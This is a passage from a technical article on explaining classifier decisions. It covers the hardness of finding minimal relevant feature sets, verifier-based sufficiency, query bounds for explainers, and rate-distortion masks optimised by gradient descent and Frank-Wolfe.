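If $F$ is unsatisfiable, its part of the classifier is always 0, and only the long conjunction can make the output 1. Any set of at most $m'$ features leaves at least one $v_i$ uniformly random, so it preserves the output with probability at most ½. The smallest 0.9-relevant set must therefore contain all $m'+1$ features of the long conjunction.

We can choose $m'$ freely, so we can make the difference between the two cases larger than the error of a given approximation algorithm. In the proof for the approximation factor $\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of features of the new classifier, $m'$ is 4,000,001. This gives $d' = 4{,}001{,}002$ and $\sqrt{d'} \approx 2000$.

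| | $F$ satisfiable | $F$ unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest 0.9-relevant set | at most 1000 | 4,000,002 |
| Size returned with approximation factor $\sqrt{d'}$ | at most about 2,000,250 | at least 4,000,002 |

We could then determine whether $F$ is satisfiable from the size of the returned set. A polynomial-time algorithm with this factor would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

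The best achievable probability is above 0.9 in the satisfiable case and at most 0.5 in the unsatisfiable case, so the difficulty does not come from borderline probabilities. A larger $p$ widens this gap. With $p=7$, for example, the probability in the unsatisfiable case falls below 0.01. The problem would therefore remain hard even with perfect estimates of every probability.

The theorem is asymptotic, however, and its strongest versions need enormous inputs. For α = 0.1, the same construction would use about $10^{33}$ features to encode a formula with 100 variables. That is still polynomial in $d$, but no real classifier has an input of this size.

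### From formulas to neural networks

The result carries over to neural networks because they can compute the same formulas. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which sum their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with 0. One such neuron computes the AND of $m$ yes/no inputs as $\max(0,\, a_1+\dots+a_m-m+1)$, however large $m$ is. NOT is $1-a$, and OR follows from the two. In SAT problems, $F$ is usually an AND of many short ORs, so a few layers can compute the whole classifier. Macdonald and colleagues note that the depth can stay constant while the number of neurons stays polynomial in $d$. An algorithm that works for every ReLU network would therefore have to work for these networks.

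But these networks are built to contain a satisfiability puzzle, and a network trained on photographs may not contain one, so the theorems don't show whether the problem is easy or hard for trained networks. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case, and that people regularly solve nonlinear optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. They conclude that any method that goes beyond a heuristic will probably need further restrictions on the problem.

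When a heuristic returns a set of features, we can confirm by sampling that the set preserves the output, but no comparable test can rule out a set a tenth of its size that also does.

Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that efficient approximations exist in some cases. A Shapley value is an average over the orders in which features can be added, so random sampling can estimate it well. Sampling is less suited to finding the size of the smallest relevant set, because a random sample of sets will usually miss the few that attain this minimum.

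### Classifiers that make counting easy

One response to these two sources of difficulty is to look for classifiers that make the count easy, such as decision trees. A decision tree tests the features in sequence and gives its prediction at the end of the path. Every input follows exactly one path, so we can count the matching completions on each path by multiplication and add up the results. In the small tree from Izza and colleagues' 2022 paper, holding one of the three features fixed leaves 16 completions. Three paths with the original prediction contain 3, 3 and 9 of them, and a path with the other prediction contains 1, which gives the 15/16 mentioned earlier. The work grows with the number of paths in the tree, not with the number of completions.

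If the counting can be done in polynomial time, deciding whether a relevant set of size $k$ exists drops to NP, because we can also check a proposed set in polynomial time. We can then find the smallest size by binary search over $k$. With 784 features, this takes about ten calls to a solver for NP problems.

Locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be removed, are even easier to find, because the search drops one feature at a time and needs only one count per attempt. For decision trees, this search takes polynomial time. Izza and colleagues call the resulting sets probabilistic abductive explanations, because logicians use "abduction" for reasoning from an outcome to what would explain it.

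They also proved a result for every way of writing classifiers in which plugging in feature values is easy. In each, a polynomial-time algorithm finds locally minimal sets for all δ if and only if one can count, in polynomial time, the inputs with a given output. Counting is necessary because any algorithm that finds these sets can be used to count. One asks it for a locally minimal set and checks whether that set can be empty, which is possible exactly when at least a fraction δ of all inputs have the original output. Repeating the test with different values of δ narrows down that fraction, which gives the count.

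Naive Bayes classifiers are a borderline case. For each class, they add up one term per feature, and they predict the class with the larger total. To count completions, Izza and colleagues round the terms to whole numbers and fill in a table of how many ways the first few features can reach each possible total. The time grows with the size of these numbers, so it is polynomial only if they stay moderate. In their experiments, using probabilities with four decimal places did not reduce accuracy.

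One of their examples predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of five stations. For a listener who likes only the first and the last station, the prediction is "young", and features 1, 2 and 5 guarantee it. At δ = 0.85, the search tries to shrink this set:

| Feature to drop | Set left | Completions that keep "young" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1,2,5} | 4 of 4 | starting point |
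| 1 | {2,5} | 6 of 8 (75%) | keep feature 1 |
| 2 | {1,5} | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | drop feature 2 |
| 5 | {1} | 9 of 16 (56%) | keep feature 5 |

The answer is {1,5}, the two stations the listener likes. The search takes less time if it starts from a set that already guarantees the prediction, because it can ignore the other features.

Izza and colleagues obtain similar results for several kinds of decision diagram, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin. Counting is not easy for general neural networks, and the 2022 paper notes that even exact methods for δ = 1 did not scale to them.

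### Guarantees for every completion

At δ = 1, a single completion with a different output shows that a set is not sufficient, so there are no probabilities to compute. The question becomes whether there *exists* a set of at most $k$ features such that *all* completions keep the output. Problems of this form, with one "exists" followed by one "for all", make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which is NP with an NP oracle. A PP oracle can solve everything that an NP oracle can, so $\Sigma_2^P$ lies inside $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$.

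The search is still impractical. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that finding a smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general neural networks. For yes/no features, the problem also has the form that defines this class, so it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. In the worst case, an exact search needs exponentially many checks, each of which is NP-hard.

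The checks are feasible for some networks. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given region. Verifiers in the CROWN family start with the range of values each input can take and compute, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the output's range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, no completion can change the label.

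The usual method, remove-and-verify, runs the same one-at-a-time search and frees a feature only if the verifier can prove that the label stays the same. With 784 pixels, it takes 784 verifier calls. If a call is inconclusive and the method keeps the feature, the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

Refaeli and colleagues warn that this method can return sets much larger than the smallest one. The result depends on the order in which features are removed. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if features 1 to 100 are all 1 or if feature 101 is 0, and an input that meets both conditions. If the method tries to free feature 101 first, it succeeds and then has to keep the other 100 fixed. If it tries feature 101 last, it ends with that feature alone. The first set is a hundred times as large as the second, even though no proper subset of either is sufficient.

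Another approach looks at which features could flip the decision. Call a set of features a minimal change set if changing features in it can flip the output while the rest stay fixed, and no proper subset has this property. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal change set. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,0)$, the minimal change sets are {1,3} and {2,3}. The minimal sets that share a feature with both are {3} and {1,2}, which are the two prime implicants given earlier. This relation lets us list all minimal sufficient sets, instead of finding only one that depends on the order in which features are removed. In their 2021 paper, Izza and colleagues extend the relation to their version of relevant sets, which caps a joint probability.

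### Small changes and random replacement

Refaeli and colleagues define sufficiency within a small ball around $x$, so the hidden features may vary only as long as the whole input stays within a distance ε of $x$. If ε limits the change in each pixel, a hidden pixel may become slightly darker or lighter, but not turn from black to white. A set of features that preserves the decision under these small changes may not preserve it under random replacement, and vice versa.

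Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the average brightness of an image is above 0.5, and we give it an image with an average of 0.6. If no pixel may change by more than 0.05, the average can't fall below 0.55, so the empty set is sufficient. But if we replace every pixel with a random brightness between 0 and 1, the classifier outputs 1 only half of the time. In general, whenever a classifier is robust to all changes of size up to ε, the smallest sufficient set within the ball of radius ε is empty. We then know that the decision is stable, but not which pixels it depends on.

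A set can also be δ-relevant without being sufficient within the ball. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 only if ten particular pixels each lie in a band of width 0.02, and otherwise outputs 1. Random replacement puts all ten pixels in their bands with probability about $10^{-17}$, so the empty set is δ-relevant for almost any δ below 1. But if the bands lie just beside the pixels' current values, a small deliberate change to the ten pixels flips the output, so the empty set is not sufficient within the ball.

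A certified set therefore concerns small disturbances, and its size depends on ε. Comparing its size with that of a δ-relevant set for the same image gives little evidence about which method is better.

### Additive models

The smallest certified set is much easier to find for some networks, such as neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs. Let each feature vary independently by at most ε, and let $\Delta_i$ be the most that feature $i$ can lower the score for the current label. These reductions add up, so the label cannot change as long as the sum of $\Delta_i$ over the free features does not exceed the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold.

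Suppose the margin is 3 and freeing each of four features can reduce it by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Freeing the first two can reduce the margin by 1.5, but freeing any three can reduce it by at least 3.5, so the smallest sufficient set holds the two features with the largest reductions. The verifier only needs to examine each feature's network separately, so the number of calls grows linearly with the number of features. A naive Bayes classifier is also a sum of this kind, and Izza and colleagues use the same sorting method to find its smallest sufficient sets.

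A purely additive model can't represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only above a certain age. Refaeli and colleagues studied models whose components may each depend on several features. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is again $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for these models, even if each component depends on at most a fixed number of features. So, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even small interactions require exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

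The difficulty comes from features that appear in several components at once. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with the score $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)+f_{23}(x_2,x_3)$ and the input $(1,0,1)$. If we hold features 1 and 3 and free feature 2, the components give:

| | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive for either value of $x_2$, so {1,3} is sufficient. But the worst value of each component is −2, and adding these gives −4, although no single value of $x_2$ produces both.

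Refaeli and colleagues avoid the difficulty by accepting this pessimistic sum. They call a set strongly sufficient if the label holds even when the free features can take different values in each component. Such a set is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. In the example, {1,3} is not strongly sufficient, so the method would also have to fix feature 2.

The method can analyse each component separately. The verifier bounds the loss for every combination of free features within a component, at most eight combinations for three features. The method then searches for the smallest set whose total loss stays within the margin by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with yes/no variables. It solves the program once with the lower bounds on the losses and once with the upper bounds. If both solutions have the same size, that is the exact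 size of the smallest set. Solving the program can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the method no longer calls the verifier for every candidate set.

They also give an algorithm for ordinary sufficiency that works if the components overlap only sparsely. On nine benchmarks, they report finding much smaller sets than standard algorithms do, often in less time, using models much more accurate than purely additive ones. Both algorithms require a network that is already a sum of small components, so they don't help with an ordinary trained image classifier.

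### How many masked evaluations an explainer needs

In the complexity theorems, the algorithm can inspect the whole classifier but has limited time. Many explanation methods, by contrast, can only mask some features and record the classifier's score. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many such evaluations any explainer needs, even with unlimited computing power.

They treat the explanation as a message and each masked evaluation as one use of a noisy channel. If $k$ of $d$ features are relevant and all sets of this size are equally likely, then identifying the right set takes

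$$\log_2\binom{d}{k}\approx k\log_2\frac dk$$

bits. Let $C$ be the capacity of the channel, the largest amount of information that one evaluation can supply about the explanation. The number of evaluations $T$ must then satisfy

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac dk.$$

If an explainer stays below this limit, the probability that it selects the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows.

In the simplest case, which needs no noise model, the classifier returns only one of two labels, so each evaluation gives at most 1 bit of information. An image with 784 pixels has about $2^{74.3}$ sets of ten pixels, and $T$ labels can distinguish at most $2^T$ of them, so an explainer needs at least 75 evaluations to identify any such set. In an easy case, it doesn't need many more. Suppose the label is "monkey" exactly when ten unknown pixels all keep their original values, and that hiding a pixel always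 changes its value. By repeatedly halving the set of candidates, hiding one half each time, we can find one of the ten pixels in at most ten evaluations, and all of them in about 100.

For models that output scores instead of labels, Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the output is the sum of the shown features' weights plus random noise, and that only $k$ weights are nonzero. LIME fits a model of this kind. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on random masks, also fits a weighted sum but usually gives every feature a nonzero weight. When every weight is nonzero, the required number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to $d$.

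These assumptions limit the result. A trained network normally has no random noise, so the same masked image gives the same score every time. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the difference between the network and the weighted sum as Gaussian noise, and describe this as a worst case that gives a *lower* bound on the capacity. But proving that an explainer must fail requires an *upper* bound, so for an actual network the formula is better read as a rough guide than as a proven limit.

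The general proof also has a gap. At one step, it drops a non-negative term from an upper bound, which is valid only if the term is zero. The term is zero if the choice of masks doesn't depend on the hidden answer, as in LIME and KernelSHAP, which draw their masks independently. The theorem as stated also allows masks that depend on the answer, but no real explainer could choose such masks unless it already had the answer.

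Even where the bound holds, it can be weak, because $C$ also counts information about the size of the weights. In one experiment, two of the 12 features have random weights with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Showing all 12 features provides 3.8 bits about the sum of the two weights but nothing about which features they belong to. Identifying the pair takes $\log_2 66 = 6.0$ bits, so the bound is only two evaluations. But three masks allow only eight patterns of shown and hidden, so some of the 12 features must share a pattern, and no method could tell them apart. Reliable identification therefore takes at least four evaluations.

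Karakaya and Ercetin compare three ways to recover the pair from the same evaluations. The first tries all 66 pairs and chooses the one that fits best. It begins to succeed when the number of evaluations is close to their estimate of the information limit. Lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero and stands in for LIME, needs more evaluations. Ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needs the most. So some failures of practical explainers come from the fitting method, even though the evaluations contain enough information.

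Another experiment uses a photograph of an astronaut. The "classifier" sums the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and adds noise, so the correct map is known. 800 evaluations are enough to find the face with a map of about 60 super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), but not with one of about 10,000 individual pixels. With 300 evaluations, the match with the correct map gets worse as the number of super-pixels approaches 150, and collapses at around 300 super-pixels.

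Karakaya and Ercetin present this collapse as an information limit, but they recover the map with ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights. Beyond 300 super-pixels, the regression has more unknown weights than evaluations. A method that uses sparsity might do better there, so the experiment doesn't show that every explainer would fail. It still supports the practical rule that, with a fixed number of evaluations, a coarser map can be more accurate than a finer one.

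They also test interactions between features by adding terms that depend on pairs of features, with fewer evaluations than features and no noise. Lasso beats ridge regression while these terms are small. Once the interactions are about as strong as the individual effects, both methods keep selecting wrong sets, because no choice of one weight per feature can reproduce the classifier's outputs.

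## Solving a relaxed problem: penalties, exact budgets and orderings

Nobody can check every set of pixels, so Macdonald and colleagues replace the search with a smoother problem. They let every entry of the mask $s$ take any value from 0 to 1, instead of treating each feature as either kept or hidden. A small change in one entry then usually changes the distortion only slightly, so we can compute which entries to raise and which to lower. Repeating these small corrections is called gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

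A feature with a fractional entry receives a blend of its original value and its random replacement. For the whole input,

$$y = s\odot x + (1-s)\odot n,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and its replacement has brightness 0.3, an entry of 0.5 gives a brightness of 0.6. The distortion $D(s)$ is still half the expected squared change in the score. The sum of the entries, $\|s\|_1=\sum_i s_i$, takes the place of the number of kept features, and the relaxed problem is

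$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\; D(s)+\lambda\|s\|_1 .$$

The positive number λ is the penalty for keeping a feature. If every entry is 0 or 1, both terms have the same values as for the corresponding set of features. A solution of this problem is called a rate-distortion explanation (RDE). *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extends the same objective to any differentiable model and to other measures of how much the output changes.

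A weighted sum illustrates the effect of λ. Let the score be $0.6x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3$, the input $(1,1,1)$, and the replacement value always 0. The full input scores 1.

| λ | Best mask | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.08 |
| 0.06 | (1, 0.67, 0) | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.005 |

As an entry rises, the distortion falls at a rate equal to the feature's weight times the current shortfall in the score. With feature 1 kept, the shortfall is 0.4, so raising feature 2's entry at first lowers the distortion at a rate of $0.3\cdot0.4=0.12$. This exceeds the penalty rate λ = 0.06, so the entry rises. The rate falls as the shortfall shrinks, and it equals λ when the entry reaches 0.67. Raising feature 3's entry would lower the distortion at a rate of only 0.02, so that entry stays at 0.

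### What a half-kept pixel means

An entry of 0.5 blends the pixel and its random replacement in equal parts, which is different from keeping the pixel with 50% probability. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.9 and its replacement has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. The blend then has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, so the classifier nearly always receives a pixel of medium brightness. If a coin flip decided between the original and the replacement, the mean would still be 0.6, but the standard deviation would be 0.33, and most values would lie near 0.9 or 0.3. A classifier may respond quite differently to a faded picture than to one in which some pixels are replaced entirely.

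The mask's entries also aren't shares of the score. In the weighted sum, the three features contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the score, but the mask for λ = 0.06 gives them 1, 0.67 and 0. Shapley values would add up to the full score of 1 here, whereas the mask's entries add up to 1.67, which measures only the size of the explanation.

The relaxed problem can also have optimal masks that do not correspond to any set. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.9$, the input is $(1,1)$, and the replacement value is 0. Mask entries just above 0.5 and 0.9 preserve the output and sum to about 1.4, whereas the smallest sufficient set contains both features and so has size 2. The two features are equally necessary, since hiding either one completely flips the output. Their entries differ because $x_1$ can move further toward 0 than $x_2$ before the output flips. Thresholding this mask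 at 0.6 to obtain a set drops $x_1$ and changes the output.

The relaxation doesn't remove the problem's hardness, because gradient descent only finds a stationary point, a mask that no small change improves to first order. Macdonald and colleagues start with every entry at 0.2 and clip the entries to between 0 and 1 after each step. They use momentum with a factor of 0.85, which carries over part of the previous step, to speed up the descent, and they shorten a step until it lowers the objective enough.

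The neuron $\max(0,\,y_1+y_2-1)$, which computes an AND, shows how this can fail. Take the input $(1,1)$ and the replacement value 0. At the starting mask $(0.2, 0.2)$, the sum $y_1+y_2$ is 0.4, so the output is 0, and raising either entry a little leaves it at 0. Only the penalty affects the mask, and it drives the mask down to $(0,0)$, where the distortion is 0.5. With λ = 0.05, keeping both features would have preserved the output perfectly, and the objective would have been 0.1. Random replacement values reduce the problem because some of them raise the sum above 1, where changing the mask changes the output.

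### Earlier masks for photographs

Two years earlier, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already computed masks for photographs by gradient descent. They describe two versions of the task. In the "preservation game", the mask should keep as little of the image as possible while the score stays high, so one minimises

$$\lambda\|s\|_1-\Phi(y).$$

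In the "deletion game", the mask should remove as little as possible while the score drops sharply, so one minimises $\lambda\|1-s\|_1+\Phi(y)$. The preservation game is close to RDE, while the deletion game is meant to find evidence necessary for the decision. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, preservation with 0/1 masks keeps features 1 and 2, but deleting either one (setting it to 0) is enough to change the output.

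Fong and Vedaldi replace hidden parts with a constant colour, noise or a strongly blurred copy of the image, and mostly use the blur. They optimise each mask against one particular replacement, without taking an expectation over random ones, so the mask can trigger oddities of the network instead of hiding the object. For a photo of a cup, the optimised mask contained structured swirls along the rim. In another image, it produced sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole that it should have deleted. Noise and constant colours made such artefacts more likely than blur did, because they create strong contrasts.

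To counter this, they randomly shift the image relative to the mask by a few pixels, so that the mask cannot depend on exact positions. They also optimise a coarse 28 by 28 mask, enlarge it eightfold, and penalise differences between neighbouring entries. With these changes, 300 gradient steps are enough to compute one mask for the image classifier GoogLeNet.

Such a mask edits the image directly, so anyone can test what it implies. In a photo of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. The score fell substantially when the blurred box was instead chosen from the learned mask.

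Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game rewards a high score, so it favours parts of the image that support the class, and a mask may raise the score above that of the full image without penalty. RDE penalises any change from the original score, so it favours parts that reproduce this particular output. It also averages over replacements, so a mask cannot succeed because of one favourable replacement.

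### Sampling, or passing means and variances through the layers

Gradient descent needs the distortion and its gradient at every step. The obvious way to estimate them is to average over a sample of random replacements. This works for any differentiable classifier, but it requires one evaluation per sample at every step, and small samples miss rare failures. In the earlier example with Bob, one filling in a hundred lowered the score so much that it dominated the distortion. A sample of 64 fillings has a 53% chance of containing no such filling, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 512.

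For neural networks, Macdonald and colleagues mainly use a second method, called assumed density filtering. The distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the output, because it splits into a bias term and a variance term. If we can compute these two numbers directly, we don't need samples. Suppose the original score is 0.97 and the output has mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.1. Then

$$D(s)=\tfrac12\bigl(0.12^2+0.1^2\bigr)=0.0122.$$

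The input's mean and variance are easy to find. Feature $i$ of the blend has mean $s_ix_i+(1-s_i)\,\mathbb E[n_i]$, and its standard deviation is $1-s_i$ times that of its replacement $n_i$, so a fully kept feature has no spread. Following the mean and variance through the network is harder. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) explains that a network is so nonlinear that its output distribution generally has no closed form. If every layer mapped some family of distributions into itself, one could update a few parameters per layer. Assumed density filtering treats the Gaussian family as if it had this property. After each layer, it replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which is also the closest Gaussian in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

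A layer first forms weighted sums. If its input has mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the sums $Wz+b$ have mean $W\mu+b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, and they are Gaussian if the input is. This step involves no approximation. Next comes the ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. For one neuron whose input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, write $\eta=\mu/\sigma$, and let $f$ and $F$ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The output then has

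$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\sigma f(\eta)+\mu F(\eta),$$

$$\operatorname{Var}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\mu\sigma f(\eta)+(\sigma^2+\mu^2)F(\eta)-\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]^2 .$$

The 2019 preprint introduces $\sigma$ as the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which would make it a variance, but the two formulas are correct only if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Macdonald and colleagues take the formulas from Gast and Roth (2018). *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* used assumed density filtering to track uncertainty through a network whose inputs carry independent Gaussian noise.

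For a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, $f(0)=0.399$ and $F(0)=0.5$. The output has mean 0.399 and variance $0.5-0.399^2=0.341$, so its standard deviation is 0.584. The mean and variance are exact, but a Gaussian with these values is negative about 25% of the time, while the true output is never negative and is exactly 0 half of the time.

The error appears one layer later. Suppose the next layer passes the value on unchanged and applies another ReLU. The value is never negative, so the second ReLU does not change it and the true mean stays at 0.399. The formula, however, treats the value as Gaussian and gives 0.485, about a fifth too high. The error is often smaller in a wide layer, where each sum combines many neurons, because sums of many weakly dependent terms tend towards a Gaussian. Still, the formulas give no bound on the error after many layers.

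Correlations between neurons are also difficult to handle, because no closed formula is known for the covariance of two neurons after a ReLU. One of the two approximations Macdonald and colleagues try, the *diagonal* variant, treats the neurons of a layer as uncorrelated and tracks only their variances. Its estimates can be badly wrong when neurons are correlated. If two neurons with variance 1 always take the same value, their sum has variance 4 and their difference has variance 0, but the diagonal variant gives 2 for both.

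The *low-rank* variant keeps the most important correlations, but its variances are less accurate. It writes the covariance of the input as $QQ^\top$, where $Q$ has only 30 columns, and updates $Q$ from layer to layer. For 784 pixels, this replaces a matrix of 614,656 entries with one of 23,520. At a ReLU, it multiplies each neuron's row of $Q$ by $F(\eta)$. For the neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, this gives a variance of $0.5^2=0.25$ instead of the exact 0.341.

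Either way, gradient descent minimises an approximation to $D(s)$. A mask may have low estimated distortion under assumed density filtering but high true distortion, so the result needs to be checked by sampling actual random replacements.

### The relevance-ordering test

The test that Macdonald and colleagues use provides this check. It also lets them compare RDE with methods whose scores are on different scales and sometimes negative. In their slides for the 2022 paper on Frank-Wolfe methods, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta illustrate the problem with scores of 0.75 and 0.15 from one method and 0.35 and 0.00 from another. These scores are not directly comparable, but the feature rankings they produce are.

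The relevance-ordering test works as follows:

1. Sort the features by relevance, highest first, and break ties at random.
2. Start from a completely random input.
3. Restore the original values in the sorted order, a growing share of the features at a time, and record the squared change from the original score.
4. Repeat with other random inputs and average the resulting curves.

This test is a variant of the pixel-flipping test that Samek and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. With a good map, the distortion drops quickly because the features restored first are the ones that recover the score. As in the earlier Boolean example, each curve gives an upper bound on the true rate-distortion function, apart from sampling error.

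The rule for ties particularly affects sparse masks. For the weighted sum $0.6x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3$, the mask $(1,0,0)$ ranks feature 1 first and leaves the other two tied. With two features restored, the distortion is 0.005 if the second is feature 2 and 0.045 if it is feature 3, for an average of 0.025. A map with the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reaches 0.005 every time. A mask that gives 0 to most of an image does not rank those pixels, so we should therefore expect it to do well at the start of the curve and less well later.

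### The 2019 results on digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues ran the test on two small image datasets, MNIST and STL-10. MNIST contains grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For MNIST they trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, which reached 99% accuracy. STL-10 contains colour photographs from ten classes, such as dogs. For STL-10 they retrained VGG-16, a standard network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, to 93.5% accuracy. They also replaced its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with layers that take the average. An average is a weighted sum, so the simple rules for means and variances apply to it.

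| | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small convolutional network | modified VGG-16 |
| Test accuracy | 99% | 93.5% |
| Images explained | 50, five per class | 50, five per class |
| Random inputs per image | 512 | 64 |
| Penalty λ | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The replacement values came from a Gaussian with the mean and the variances (or the low-rank covariance) of the training images. Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods: layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep Taylor decomposition, sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME.

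On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. For an image of a six, both the diagonal and the low-rank variant marked an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, the distortion again fell fastest for RDE when few pixels were restored, but other methods had lower distortion at some higher rates. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because their masks mark only a small part of the image. The two variants differed more on the photographs in STL-10, where the low-rank one marked finer details in a dog's face.

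The STL-10 result favours RDE for users who want a short explanation, since they care most about the start of the curve, but it does not show that RDE is better in general. The evidence is also modest because the curves are averages over 50 images per dataset, and RDE has an advantage over methods with other aims because it minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The MNIST result shows that the approximations were good enough to find useful masks, since the test used real random inputs.

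The penalties in the table are also hard to interpret, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the network's scores. If scores lay between 0 and 1, the distortion could never exceed 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for one fully kept pixel would equal that maximum, so the entries of the best mask could add up to at most 1. λ = 0.5 works because Macdonald and colleagues explained the raw score before softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and raw scores have no such limit. Multiplying a network's raw scores by 10 multiplies the distortion by 100, so λ must also be 100 times larger to give the same mask. They chose both values of λ by testing candidates on one image per dataset.

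### A fixed budget in place of a penalty

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to penalties for a related reason. Fong and Vedaldi's earlier method balanced the score against the mask's area and smoothness, which have no common unit. Different penalties give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi therefore fix the share of the image that the mask keeps, and look for the smooth mask of that size with the highest score.

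To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask's entries and compare them with the ideal list, which has the right number of zeros followed by ones. For four pixels and an area of 50%, the ideal list is $(0,0,1,1)$. The mask $(0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1)$, once sorted, is at a squared distance of 0.22 from this list, while $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ is at a squared distance of 1, although its entries add up to about the same total. The comparison therefore penalises partly kept pixels as well as wrong areas. A weight still multiplies this term in the objective, but it is set as large as is numerically feasible, so its exact value has little effect on the mask.

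Fong and colleagues compute masks for six areas between 5% and 80% of the image and choose the smallest one whose score reaches that of the full image. For a photo of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image was enough to exceed the original score. They conclude that no smaller mask would reach the required score, but this holds only if gradient descent found the best mask for every area, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

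A penalty on the rate also makes some set sizes unattainable. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the lowest distortions with zero, one and two kept features are 0.1875, 0.125 and 0. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ per feature changes these values to 0.1875, $0.125+\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. The single feature has a lower value than the empty set only if $\lambda$ is below 0.0625, and a lower value than the pair only if $\lambda$ is above 0.125, so no $\lambda$ makes a one-feature set optimal.

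In their Frank-Wolfe paper, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta therefore return to a cap on the rate. Rate-constrained RDE (RC-RDE) is the problem

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d} D(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|s\|_1\le k .$$

The user chooses $k$, and rescaling the score no longer matters. The cap applies to the sum of the entries, so a budget of 50 allows 50 fully kept pixels or 100 half-kept ones. Kutyniok's exact version allows only entries of 0 and 1, which rules out half-kept pixels.

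### One Frank-Wolfe step

A gradient step can push the mask over budget, so the solver has to bring it back. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, keeps the mask within budget throughout. At each step it approximates the distortion by a linear function, finds the permitted mask that minimises this function, and moves the current mask part of the way towards it.

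Suppose there are four features, the budget is $k=2$, and the current mask is $s=(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. Let the gradient of the distortion be

$$g=(-0.04,\;0.01,\;-0.09,\;-0.02).$$

A negative entry means that keeping more of this feature lowers the distortion. The mask that minimises the linear function puts a 1 at the most negative entries, up to the budget, and a 0 elsewhere. Here that is $v=(1,0,1,0)$. With a step size of 0.5, the new mask is

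$$s+0.5\,(v-s)=(0.75,\;0.25,\;0.75,\;0.25).$$

Its entries add up to 2, so it stays within the budget. The linear approximation predicts that the distortion falls by $0.5\cdot0.06=0.03$. Feature 4 loses weight, although keeping more of it would help, because the same weight reduces the distortion more when it goes to features 1 and 3.

Projected gradient descent with a step size of 1 would first move to $(0.54, 0.49, 0.59, 0.52)$. These entries add up to 2.14, so it would then subtract 0.035 from each to get $(0.505, 0.455, 0.555, 0.485)$. This mask is permitted too, but its four entries are still nearly equal. Frank-Wolfe masks tend to be sparser early on. If Frank-Wolfe starts from an empty mask, each step adds at most $k$ new features, so after ten steps with $k=50$, at most 500 of the 784 pixels have a nonzero entry.

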